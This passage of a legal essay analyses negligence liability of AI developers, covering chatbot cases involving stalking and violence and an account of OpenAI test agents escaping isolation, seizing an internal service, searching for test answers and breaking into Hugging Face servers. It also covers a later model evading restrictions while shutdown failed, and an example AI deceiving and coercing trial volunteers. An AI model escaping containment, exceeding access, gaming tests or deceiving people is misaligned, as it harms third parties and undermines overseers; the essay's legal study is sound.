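But human reviewers, rather than software, can decide whom to report. If they clear 99% of the innocent people and keep 90% of the planners, they will refer 648 planners and about 800 others. Almost half of the referrals would then be correct, a rate most police forces would probably welcome. A duty that begins only after trained staff conclude that a threat is credible would therefore avoid most of the false alarms, and the Tumbler Ridge claimants say that staff had reached that conclusion in their case.

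Privacy law is not much of an obstacle either. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may disclose, but it has an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that it notifies the police about any "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so it already accepts that safety can outweigh privacy, and the dispute is over the threshold for notifying them.

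If the duty depends on what staff actually know, a company could avoid it by employing no reviewers. *Tarasoff* partly deals with this by also covering what a therapist should have determined, but AI companies have no established professional standard for reading chats. A legislature could set one. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that letting companies regulate themselves, rather than requiring them to report violent threats, exposes the public to these risks.

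### Doe v. OpenAI and negligent entrustment

Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend can be liable to a pedestrian the friend hits. This is negligent entrustment, which means supplying a thing to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), K-Mart sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who shot his former girlfriend with it and left her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could sue K-Mart.

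A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe makes this claim against OpenAI. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026), concerns a former boyfriend who came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, rated him "a level 10 in sanity", and produced dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and business contacts.

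On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI upheld its decision the same day, but a day later it told him the closure had been a mistake and restored his access. On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up. The man went on to threaten her. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

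Entrustment suits these facts better than a duty to warn. Doe already knew that the man was stalking her, so a warning from OpenAI would have told her relatively little. Restoring his account was an affirmative act, much like handing back car keys. The Tumbler Ridge claimants can't make this argument about the first account, which OpenAI closed and never restored.

The evidence about August is weaker than it first appears. Doe says the reviewer restored an account containing a chat titled "Violence list expansion", but her source for the title is a screenshot the man sent her almost a month later, and she has not seen his chat logs. A reviewer might have had good reason to think the software had wrongly flagged odd medical theories as a weapons plot. OpenAI's conduct after 13 November is harder to defend, because by then Doe had described the exact danger and named the user and the victim.

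Doe also faces limits on damages. Entrustment cases usually involve physical injury, but her complaint describes panic attacks, severe distress and a damaged reputation. Courts are cautious about compensating distress on its own, though more willing when the defendant owed a duty directly to the claimant.

A temporary order on the man's account gave Doe some protection before trial. A court makes such an order to keep the situation safe until it can hear the dispute properly, without deciding whether the company was negligent. Blocking one account burdens OpenAI very little, and the danger came from a particular man whom a criminal court had ordered released on 8 April 2026, the day before Doe sued. Tamlyn Hunt, by contrast, had asked a court to remove OpenAI's products from a whole state because of what AI might do. But an order like Doe's affects a user who is not a party to the case, and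 he could open another account or switch to another chatbot.

### A victim who never used the product

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man with paranoid delusions, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had agreed with him that she was spying on him. His estate brought a separate federal suit. *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* (Kang, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the second case "parallel" to the first and asked for its dismissal. On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg rejected the argument that the estates were improperly shopping for a court, according to The Answer San Diego.

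Adams' estate does not need to establish a duty to warn, because it alleges that ChatGPT made her son more dangerous. If that is true, it hardly matters that she was not a customer. A motorist owes care to pedestrians as well as passengers, and in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) the California Supreme Court held that bystanders can sue over a defective car. The court reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a safer one.

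Several of OpenAI's defences in *Raine* therefore do not work against Adams' estate, because she accepted no terms of use, ignored no warnings, and did not misuse ChatGPT. The estate of the man who killed her is in a much weaker position on all three points, and it must also persuade a jury to award money for the death of someone who had just killed another person. But Adams' estate must address a question about causation, because another person killed her.

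### Would a warning have prevented the shooting?

To win on the failure to warn, the Tumbler Ridge claimants must show that the shooting would probably not have happened if OpenAI had called the police. This is uncertain. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did call the police, and they let Poddar go.

After the shooting, the RCMP said officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. OpenAI can argue that the police already knew about the danger and one more report would have changed nothing. The claimants can argue that officers who knew that history would have taken a report about gun violence seriously, and that they evidently had the power to remove guns.

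The eight months between the flag and the attack make the claim harder to prove. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the police would have visited, a 70% chance that a visit would have led them to remove guns or arrange treatment, and a 60% chance that these measures would still have been working in February. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 34%

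which is below the 50% that the claimants need. These figures are invented, and juries rarely do this kind of arithmetic, but OpenAI's experts could make the same point in words.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also says that the shooter disliked ChatGPT's updates in autumn 2025, said she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. This is useful evidence against the claim that ChatGPT drove her to attack, but not against the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, who could have visited her whichever chatbot she was using.

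OpenAI can then argue that the shooter's crime was a superseding cause. As with suicide, many courts reject this argument when the risk of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. K-Mart could not escape liability by arguing that the drunk man chose to fire the rifle, because the risk that he would fire it was the reason not to sell it to him. If OpenAI had a duty to report a user who might shoot people, the shooting can hardly count as a superseding cause. The argument is stronger in the Florida State case if OpenAI had no reason to expect violence.

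Even when a crime does not break the causal link, it can reduce what the company pays. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked a woman in a bar's car park, and the jury assigned 75% of the fault to him, 20% to the bar and 5% to her. A California appeal court held that the bar owed only its 20% share of her damages for pain and suffering. If a jury valued a family's grief at $10 million and assigned OpenAI 20% of the fault, OpenAI would pay $2 million. It could still owe all of any financial loss, such as medical bills.

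### Warning about a user and warning about a model

A developer that learns a user is dangerous can tell the police in confidence, and officers can visit that person. Whether the developer must do so is a difficult legal question, because the danger comes partly or wholly from the user, who also has a claim to privacy.

When the model itself is dangerous, the developer created the risk, so a claimant does not need *Tarasoff* or a special relationship. Manufacturers already have to warn about dangers that users would not expect, and such a warning would not compromise any user's privacy. But a claimant would struggle to show who would have acted on it. A public notice that the right prompts could get ChatGPT to give advice about weapons would not have protected the students in Tumbler Ridge, and it might have helped the next attacker.

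A ruling that OpenAI should have called the RCMP would therefore only weakly support a claim that a developer must publish its halt plan. It would better support a claim by someone the developer could have warned directly. For example, if a developer's tests showed that a new model could break into a particular hospital's network, the hospital would be as easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff was, and its staff, if warned, could disconnect the vulnerable machines.

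## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face: harm caused during testing

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was using the models, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore can't blame a user, as it can in the suits over suicides and shootings. Hugging Face did not sue, so no court has considered whether OpenAI was negligent. But both companies published accounts detailed enough to analyze the negligence claim Hugging Face could have brought.

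### From the test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without its usual filters for blocking hacking, to find the limit of what the models could do. An isolated environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

That isolation had failed before July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traces unintended internet access to 26 May, when agents (models that can act on their own, for example by running code) got online during training. An internal team noticed an instance at about that time.

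On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff found that agents were passing messages through an internal software service and using it to move around the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. It took the service offline and began fixing the vulnerabilities it had found. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

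Some of them searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. Between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible.

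OpenAI did not know either that its agents were responsible for the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about its internal network led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, nine days after its agents first broke in, it connected the alert to the attack and told Hugging Face.

### Demands, a subpoena and a second escape

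Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he then demanded that OpenAI release the full record of what its agents did and commit $100 million of computing power to help people build cyber defences.

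The $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes Delangue as seeing the incident as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure. A lawsuit might also have been a poor way to get his first demand met, because courts often order that documents handed over in discovery stay confidential.

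Hugging Face could probably still sue, since California generally allows two or three years for claims of this kind. But in December, CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with Delangue described the company as "in the process of being acquired by Nvidia". A company normally keeps its legal claims when its shares change hands, so if the deal closes, Nvidia would in practice decide whether to sue OpenAI, one of Nvidia's major customers.

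On 3 August, Alabama and 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the work was under control, according to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August. He is investigating whether the company broke the state's consumer protection laws and has not found that it did. His subpoena could produce the internal records that a private claimant would want.

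On 20 September, another OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training and put questions to a public chatbot. Its task was an ordinary one, to find out who had written a blog post. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert of the highest level about 12 minutes after the model first succeeded, and a person was looking at it three minutes later.

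The system that should then have automatically ended the run failed, and staff were confused about whether it had stopped. The run continued for two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reports. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

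### Does a developer owe care to strangers during testing?

Duty is easier to establish here than in any of the earlier cases, at least for physical harm. OpenAI trained the models, removed some of their safeguards and ran them on its own machines. Under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a defendant that creates a risk owes reasonable care even without a special relationship. Lime could argue that a drunk rider caused the crash in Denver, but no comparable third party's actions came between OpenAI's conduct and the harm to Hugging Face.

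Hugging Face's claim should not fail just because it had nothing to do with the test. In the English case *Weller v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), the judge assumed that a virus had escaped from a laboratory and infected nearby cattle. He accepted that the institute owed a duty of care to the cattle's owners, who had no connection to its research. He held that it owed none to auctioneers who lost business when the authorities closed the local markets, because the virus could not damage anything they owned. OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face is in the auctioneers' position, and that argument threatens the claim much more than the fact that the harm began in a test.

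OpenAI could also argue that liability would discourage useful testing. Developers need to know how well a model can hack before choosing safeguards for it, and California courts consider the effect of a duty on the community. But a duty to test carefully would not stop OpenAI from testing. It would also be odd for a company to owe less care when it runs a model without safeguards than when it sells one with them.

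### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI's technical report blames the intrusion on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible test questions, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. OpenAI may be right that nobody could have predicted this combination, but negligence law does not require the exact combination to be foreseeable.

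In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth whose door had jammed. The California Supreme Court let him take his case to a jury because the phone company needed to foresee only the general character of the accident, not exactly how it would happen. A car had hit an earlier booth at the same spot less than two years before.

OpenAI had similar notice. By 7 July its staff had seen agents get online without permission, move through the internal network and take over a service. It was also testing those agents' ability to break into computer systems. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had already used the hypothetical of a model escaping from a test and damaging other people's computers.

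In May, during separate training runs, OpenAI's agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and created a repository on the site with them. OpenAI's best reply, that before the July break-in its agents had caused trouble only inside its own network, is therefore not quite true. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected. A claimant would want to know whether OpenAI noticed the May activity at the time or only found it in the later investigation.

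The knowledge was also spread across different groups. One team saw the warning signs in May, on-call staff saw more in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI could not defend itself just by saying its leaders were unaware, because the law generally treats employees' knowledge as the company's. But a judge might hesitate to combine what different employees knew when no one person knew all of it.

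OpenAI would find it very hard to call the September escape unforeseeable, because it had described the July incident as a "warning shot" less than a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so other developers have had notice too. But the September model apparently did nothing worse than question a chatbot, so nobody has suffered the damage that a negligence claim requires.

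OpenAI might argue that the agents' own choices were a superseding cause, like a stranger's crime. This argument would probably fail because a model is not a legal person, and a court would most likely see it as equipment that OpenAI was operating. Even if the court treated the agents like human burglars, the risk that they would break into something was the reason for isolating them.

### Was the testing careless?

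Removing the filters was probably reasonable, because a test with them on would not have measured what the models could do. But removing them made the remaining precautions more important.

OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. TechSpot reports that some security researchers instead blame a badly configured test environment. A jury might well forgive a company for missing an unknown flaw once, but it would be less forgiving of OpenAI for restarting the tests on 7 July with a rebuilt version of the service that agents had taken over the month before.

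The evidence on monitoring is worse for OpenAI. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the software after the incident, so it could argue that the July version might have done less well.

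Monitoring would not have cost much either. Suppose the test used $1 million of computing power and a break-in would do $10 million of harm. At OpenAI's later estimate of 20% of computing costs, monitoring would have cost $200,000. Under Hand's formula, it was worth paying for if it had more than a 1 in 50 chance of preventing the break-in. Given what staff saw in June, the chance was probably higher than that.

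The third possible breach concerns the rules for stopping a run. OpenAI already had a plan, since it refers to an "existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan". In August it promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

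The evidence rule on later precautions limits how Hugging Face could use those improvements as evidence, but courts often admit a company's analysis of what went wrong. In its August blog post, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". The claimant's lawyer would quote the stronger wording in the blog post.

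By September, OpenAI had published a 30-minute rule, but the run continued for two and a half hours after a highest-level alert. OpenAI appears to have broken its own rule, although staff may have thought they had already stopped the run. In that case, the fault lies in OpenAI's failure to make its shutdown system reliable, and a claimant would ask how often OpenAI had tested that system.

### Would a halt plan have prevented the break-in?

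To win on a planning failure, Hugging Face would have to prove that an adequate plan would have included a trigger for stopping the test, and that the facts met it. It would also have to prove that someone would have noticed in time, that OpenAI would have followed the plan, and that stopping would have prevented the loss.

There were several points at which OpenAI might have stopped:

| Date | What staff had seen | Time before the break-in on 11 July | What is not publicly known |
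|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | About six weeks | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | Agents moving through the internal network | Two weeks | Why on-call staff thought it safe to continue |
| 7 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Four days | Who approved the restart, and what they knew |
| By about 10 July | Nothing, because the reasoning monitor was not running | More than a day | How well July's version would have worked |

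NIST's suggested halt action, GV-1.3-007, leaves developers to decide what should trigger a halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt when a model reaches a Critical level of ability, and a plan limited to that might not have covered a leaking test environment. A rule to stop whenever a model gets online from a test that forbids it would have applied on 26 May. Hugging Face's expert would have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have had such a rule. This seems plausible, since the environment was meant to keep the models offline, but finding a rival developer that had already written one would help a great deal.

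If OpenAI's existing response plan already required a stop in these circumstances, Hugging Face would not need to propose a better plan. It would first ask for the version of OpenAI's plan that was in force in June.

Noticing a problem in time is normally a serious obstacle, but OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble in May, June and early July. They failed to put the signs together. A plan would have helped only if it had required the team that saw signs in May to report them to the people who later decided whether to restart.

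The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI would have obeyed a safety plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a different internal model after failures that its earlier tests had not caught. But on 27 June the on-call staff considered stopping and decided against it. They would presumably have done the same under a plan that left the decision to their judgement, so Hugging Face would have to argue for a plan that required them to stop.

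Hugging Face's claim is weakest on whether a better plan would have prevented the loss, because OpenAI did stop the tests. It suspended them on about 5 July, repaired the faults it knew about and resumed two days later. By the next day, agents had found a new way out. If OpenAI had stopped on 27 June and made the same repairs, the break-in might have happened on a different date. Hugging Face would have to show that a good plan would have kept the tests off until someone understood why the agents kept leaving. The condition for restarting therefore matters more than the condition for stopping, and NIST's one-sentence suggestion covers only stopping.

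A halt in May might also have helped by letting OpenAI fix its training early, which might have produced a model less inclined to break out. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident, and that the model mainly responsible was trained while agents could still message one another. However, OpenAI says only that the training "may have contributed".

Halting only part of the test might also have been enough. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages during the incident came from that group. Withdrawing those 198 tasks would have been a small burden. But OpenAI found this pattern after the incident, so Hugging Face would need evidence that a careful company would have looked for impossible tasks beforehand.

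Courts sometimes shift the burden of proving causation to the defendant when its failure to take a precaution also left the claimant without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the owners prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. Hugging Face could ask a court to shift the burden in the same way, but OpenAI's logs recorded the agents' actions in great detail, so a judge may see less need for it. Some reformers would ease the claimant's burden of proof more generally after an AI system malfunctions.

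### What if the complaint is that OpenAI published no plan?

A claimant who relies on failure to publish must also show that an outsider would have read the plan and done something that changed events. It is hard to identify who that would have been. Hugging Face could not have learned which flaws to fix from a general statement of when OpenAI stops its tests. An outside expert might have spotted that the plan lacked a rule for restarting, but OpenAI would then have had to accept the criticism and act on it before 7 July.

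A private warning would have been far more useful. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face in May that its agents were using exposed tokens, Hugging Face would have had several weeks before the attack to search for others and cancel them. On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and agents used some of them in the attack. It isn't known whether those 14 were already exposed in May, or whether OpenAI knew enough then to give a warning.

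### Which losses could Hugging Face recover?

In its disclosure, Hugging Face gave no figure for its losses but said it had rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists, and that its staff had worked around the clock. Whether it could recover these costs depends on the economic loss rule.

The rule exists partly because financial harm spreads much further than physical harm. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a months-long gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses sued over lost trade. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely financial loss, because the court saw no workable way to decide which businesses should be able to claim. A claimant whose property is damaged, though, can usually recover the financial losses that result.

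So Hugging Face would try to show that the agents damaged its servers. The law on this is unsettled. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court held that this did not injure Intel's computers, because they worked as well as before. Intel had sued for deliberate interference with property, but a court could apply the same reasoning to an intruder who only read and copied files.

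Courts in two insurance cases disagreed on whether losing data counts as physical loss or damage. A federal judge in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that computers that lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. A California appeal court held in *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003) that losing a database was not a physical loss.

Hugging Face has a better argument than Intel did, because the agents altered its systems and it had to rebuild machines it could no longer trust. OpenAI would cite *In re TJX* (2009), in which a federal appeals court rejected a negligence claim by banks after hackers stole card data from a retailer. The court rejected the claim because the banks' losses did not result from the physical destruction of property.

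| Loss | If the court accepts that the servers were damaged | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding servers | Recoverable | Probably not |
| Investigating the break-in | Probably recoverable as part of the repair | Probably not |
| Copies of private code and data | Only if Hugging Face can prove a resulting loss | Probably not |
| Customers who left | Recoverable if the damage drove them away | Probably not |
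| Time that users spent replacing their own access tokens | Not recoverable by users who had no damaged property | Not recoverable |

Some courts make exceptions. In *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak from a railway tank car forced an airline to evacuate its offices for twelve hours. The New Jersey Supreme Court let the airline sue for lost business because it belonged to an identifiable group that the railway could have expected to harm. Hugging Face could make the same argument if OpenAI knew about the tokens in May, but most states have not followed New Jersey.

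Other kinds of claim avoid the rule. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, but it requires knowing or intentional conduct and excludes claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face might have a stronger claim for breach of contract, because OpenAI was its customer. If the terms of service prohibited this conduct and covered agents using other people's accounts, Hugging Face could claim financial losses without proving that anything was damaged.

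### Was Hugging Face careless too?

OpenAI would also blame Hugging Face's own security. The agents got in through two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed user-uploaded datasets. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response. The rule against using later precautions to prove fault can protect claimants as well as defendants, so OpenAI would have difficulty relying on that improvement.

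Any fault on Hugging Face's part would reduce its damages. The users who exposed their credentials and the supplier of the faulty internal service may both have been careless, but under California's rule on financial loss, OpenAI could still have to pay their shares and then try to recover the money from them.

OpenAI's two main defences also conflict. One is that it could not have foreseen the attack, which it has called "an unprecedented cyber incident". The other is that Hugging Face should have been ready for it. But OpenAI had watched these agents break its own controls for weeks, while Hugging Face had never heard of them. If even OpenAI could not reasonably have expected the attack, it is hard to see why Hugging Face should have.

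## Proposals for harm too large to compensate or too hard to prove

Hugging Face could afford to rebuild its servers, and OpenAI published enough for outsiders to work out most of what had gone wrong. In a worse accident, the victims' losses could exceed everything the developer and its insurers can pay, and the developer could keep the evidence of its carelessness private.

### When the company cannot pay

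Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss (these figures are invented). If that happens, the company goes bankrupt after paying at most a tenth of the damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the company bears at most $100 million of it, so its incentive to prevent the loss is much too weak.

A safety programme that costs $50 million a year would cut the risk by a tenth, avoiding $100 million of expected loss a year. Leaving it out is therefore negligent under Hand's formula. Whether the company adopts it depends on the liability rule, as Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), an economic analysis of defendants who cannot pay in full.

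Under strict liability, the company pays after a catastrophe whether or not it ran the programme. The programme cuts its expected liability of $100 million a year by only a tenth, or $10 million, so the company won't spend $50 million on it. Under negligence, a company that runs the programme owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway, so the programme removes the whole $100 million of expected liability and is well worth its cost.

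A company that can pay only a tenth of the harm may therefore still take care, but only if a court would probably hold it liable for failing to. If claimants had a one in four chance of proving that the programme was missing, the company would expect to pay $25 million a year and would skip the programme. It would run the programme only if it thought the chance was at least 50%. A company's inability to pay is therefore a far more serious problem when breach is hard to prove.

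### Why Ramakrishnan defends negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI would replace negligence with something stricter. Some favour products liability or strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Others favour vicarious liability, under which a developer would be liable for its model's wrongs much as an employer is liable for an employee's. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should remain the foundation, with some changes.

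One advantage of negligence is its breadth. The general duty of care covers a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and one that carelessly gives a dangerous but non-defective model to the wrong customer. Products liability would have difficulty covering either. Ramakrishnan also thinks products liability could lead jurors to focus on the finished product and its consumers, and to give less attention to the developer's procedures and everyone else. A halt plan is a procedure, and most of the people it protects are not customers, so a claimant who complains about a missing plan is probably better off suing in negligence.

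The other main reason is that AI models benefit people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would do $10 billion of good, mostly by helping people fix them, and $2 billion of harm in the hands of criminals. The developer would earn $1 billion. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would withhold the model even though releasing it would make the public $8 billion better off. In a negligence case, the court can consider the wider benefits, so a careful developer can release the model.

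Ramakrishnan's defence is mostly about effects on society, not fairness between the litigants. For risks as large as a biological catastrophe, Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that preventing harm matters far more than such fairness. Readers who think a company should pay for any injury it causes, however careful it was, will find this less persuasive.

### When a model behaves like a wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan sees two weaknesses in existing negligence law. The first is that it imposes no general duty to guard against purely financial or emotional harm. As a result, the customer defrauded by a sales agent goes uncompensated, and so does a child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot talks to them sexually.

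Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things the law forbids people to do, such as theft or fraud, and would still be liable only if they had been careless. Breaking into a computer network is a crime when a person does it, so this rule would help a company in Hugging Face's position recover the cost of an investigation without proving that its servers were damaged. The rule would not cover ordinary mistakes, such as a poor sales forecast.

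The second weakness is that negligence can be hard to prove. In an example much like the Soelberg case, a chatbot agrees with a psychotic user's delusions about his mother, and he kills her. It seems unfair to make her family find out exactly which step the developer neglected. Ramakrishnan expects that they usually could, because such extreme behaviour suggests there is evidence to find. But having to search for it costs money, makes the result less certain and lowers the settlement they can get, so some families might not sue at all.

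Negligence law already partly addresses the difficulty of proof through *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had been careless, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI, the behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the jury may find the developer negligent without any further evidence of breach. The claimant must still prove the injury and its cause. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan suggests three ways to define a malfunction:

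- the model did something that would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it;
- it violated society's clear expectations about safety;
- it acted against the developer's own specific intentions, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had.

Under the doctrine, a claimant would no longer need to explain what a missing halt plan would have required. The developer would need to persuade the jury that it took care despite what its model did, and records showing that staff followed a halt plan would be some of its best evidence.

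The comparison with the barrel is imperfect because careful warehouse owners can prevent nearly all their barrels from falling, whereas nobody knows how to make a model that never misbehaves. If one conversation in a hundred million goes terribly wrong, a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day will produce ten such conversations daily, even if its developer took every reasonable precaution. Treating each of these as carelessness would come close to the strict liability that Judge Cason rejected in *Walters*. The inference of carelessness is fairer where competitors' models reliably avoid the same behaviour.

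The doctrine also helps less with misuse, because a model that competently follows a terrorist's instructions has not obviously malfunctioned unless its developer trained it to refuse.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and from disclosing what they find. A company's research can count against it, as Google's did in *Garcia*. This is a serious problem because the public relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

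Kierans and colleagues say almost the opposite, that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. Both claims can be true, depending mostly on what it costs to fix the problem.

Suppose a developer suspects a flaw and would owe an expected $100 million if claimants were certain to prove that it had been careless. This figure is invented, and for simplicity it ignores the accidents a repair would prevent.

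| What the developer does | Chance that claimants prove carelessness | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | 20% | $20 million |
| Investigates, finds the flaw and ignores it | 80% | $80 million |
| Investigates, fixes the flaw and keeps records | 5% | $5 million plus the cost of the repair |

If the repair costs less than $15 million, investigating is the cheapest choice, and Kierans and colleagues are right. If it costs more, the company saves money by not investigating, as Ramakrishnan fears. Kierans and colleagues' claim is also more convincing when a jury would hold missing records against the company, or when an insurer charges less to companies that keep good records.

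Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour, so claimants might have a 60% chance of winning against a company that never investigated. With the other figures unchanged, the company would then investigate and pay for any repair that cost less than $55 million. The doctrine is meant to spare claimants the cost of gathering proof, but it would also leave companies with much less to gain from not investigating.

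The proposal would do less to encourage disclosure. A company that has found and fixed a flaw may still prefer not to disclose it, since people hurt before the repair could use the information in a lawsuit. Strict liability doesn't solve this either, because claimants must still prove what caused their injuries, and the company's records may contain the evidence.

Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability law cannot solve the problem and calls for regulation under which public bodies or neutral experts would check that developers are investigating risks properly. A halt plan that requires staff to stop when a test finds a dangerous ability does nothing if the company avoids running the test.

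### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised Illinois's immunity bill, proposes a stricter approach in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review. He argues that courts should treat developing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

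Frontier models plausibly meet the first condition, because their developers say they do not yet know how to make these models reliably safe. The second is open to dispute, because more than a billion people use AI but only a few companies train frontier models.

Weil objects to negligence because it directs the court to particular precautions. A claimant can argue that the developer should have run another test, but a jury is unlikely to decide that the developer should not have built the model. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider whether to build the model at all, because it will pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

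In discussing SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should face consequences whether or not the state can prove that their safety plan was inadequate. Otherwise, they may focus on meeting formal requirements instead of making the system safe. On this view, it is good that a halt plan would matter less in court. A company would still have reason to write one if it expected the plan to prevent accidents.

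The same commentary treats the effect on innovation as the strongest objection to strict liability and answers that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete if developers receive only part of the benefit they create. In the earlier example of the model that finds software flaws, the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only a tenth of the benefit.

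### Punishing near misses

Strict liability alone does not help when a loss is too large for the company ever to pay. Weil proposes charging the company earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. They suffer expensive but treatable injuries. A court can easily calculate compensation for these injuries, but a system that does this might have done something much worse. Weil would let the court add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

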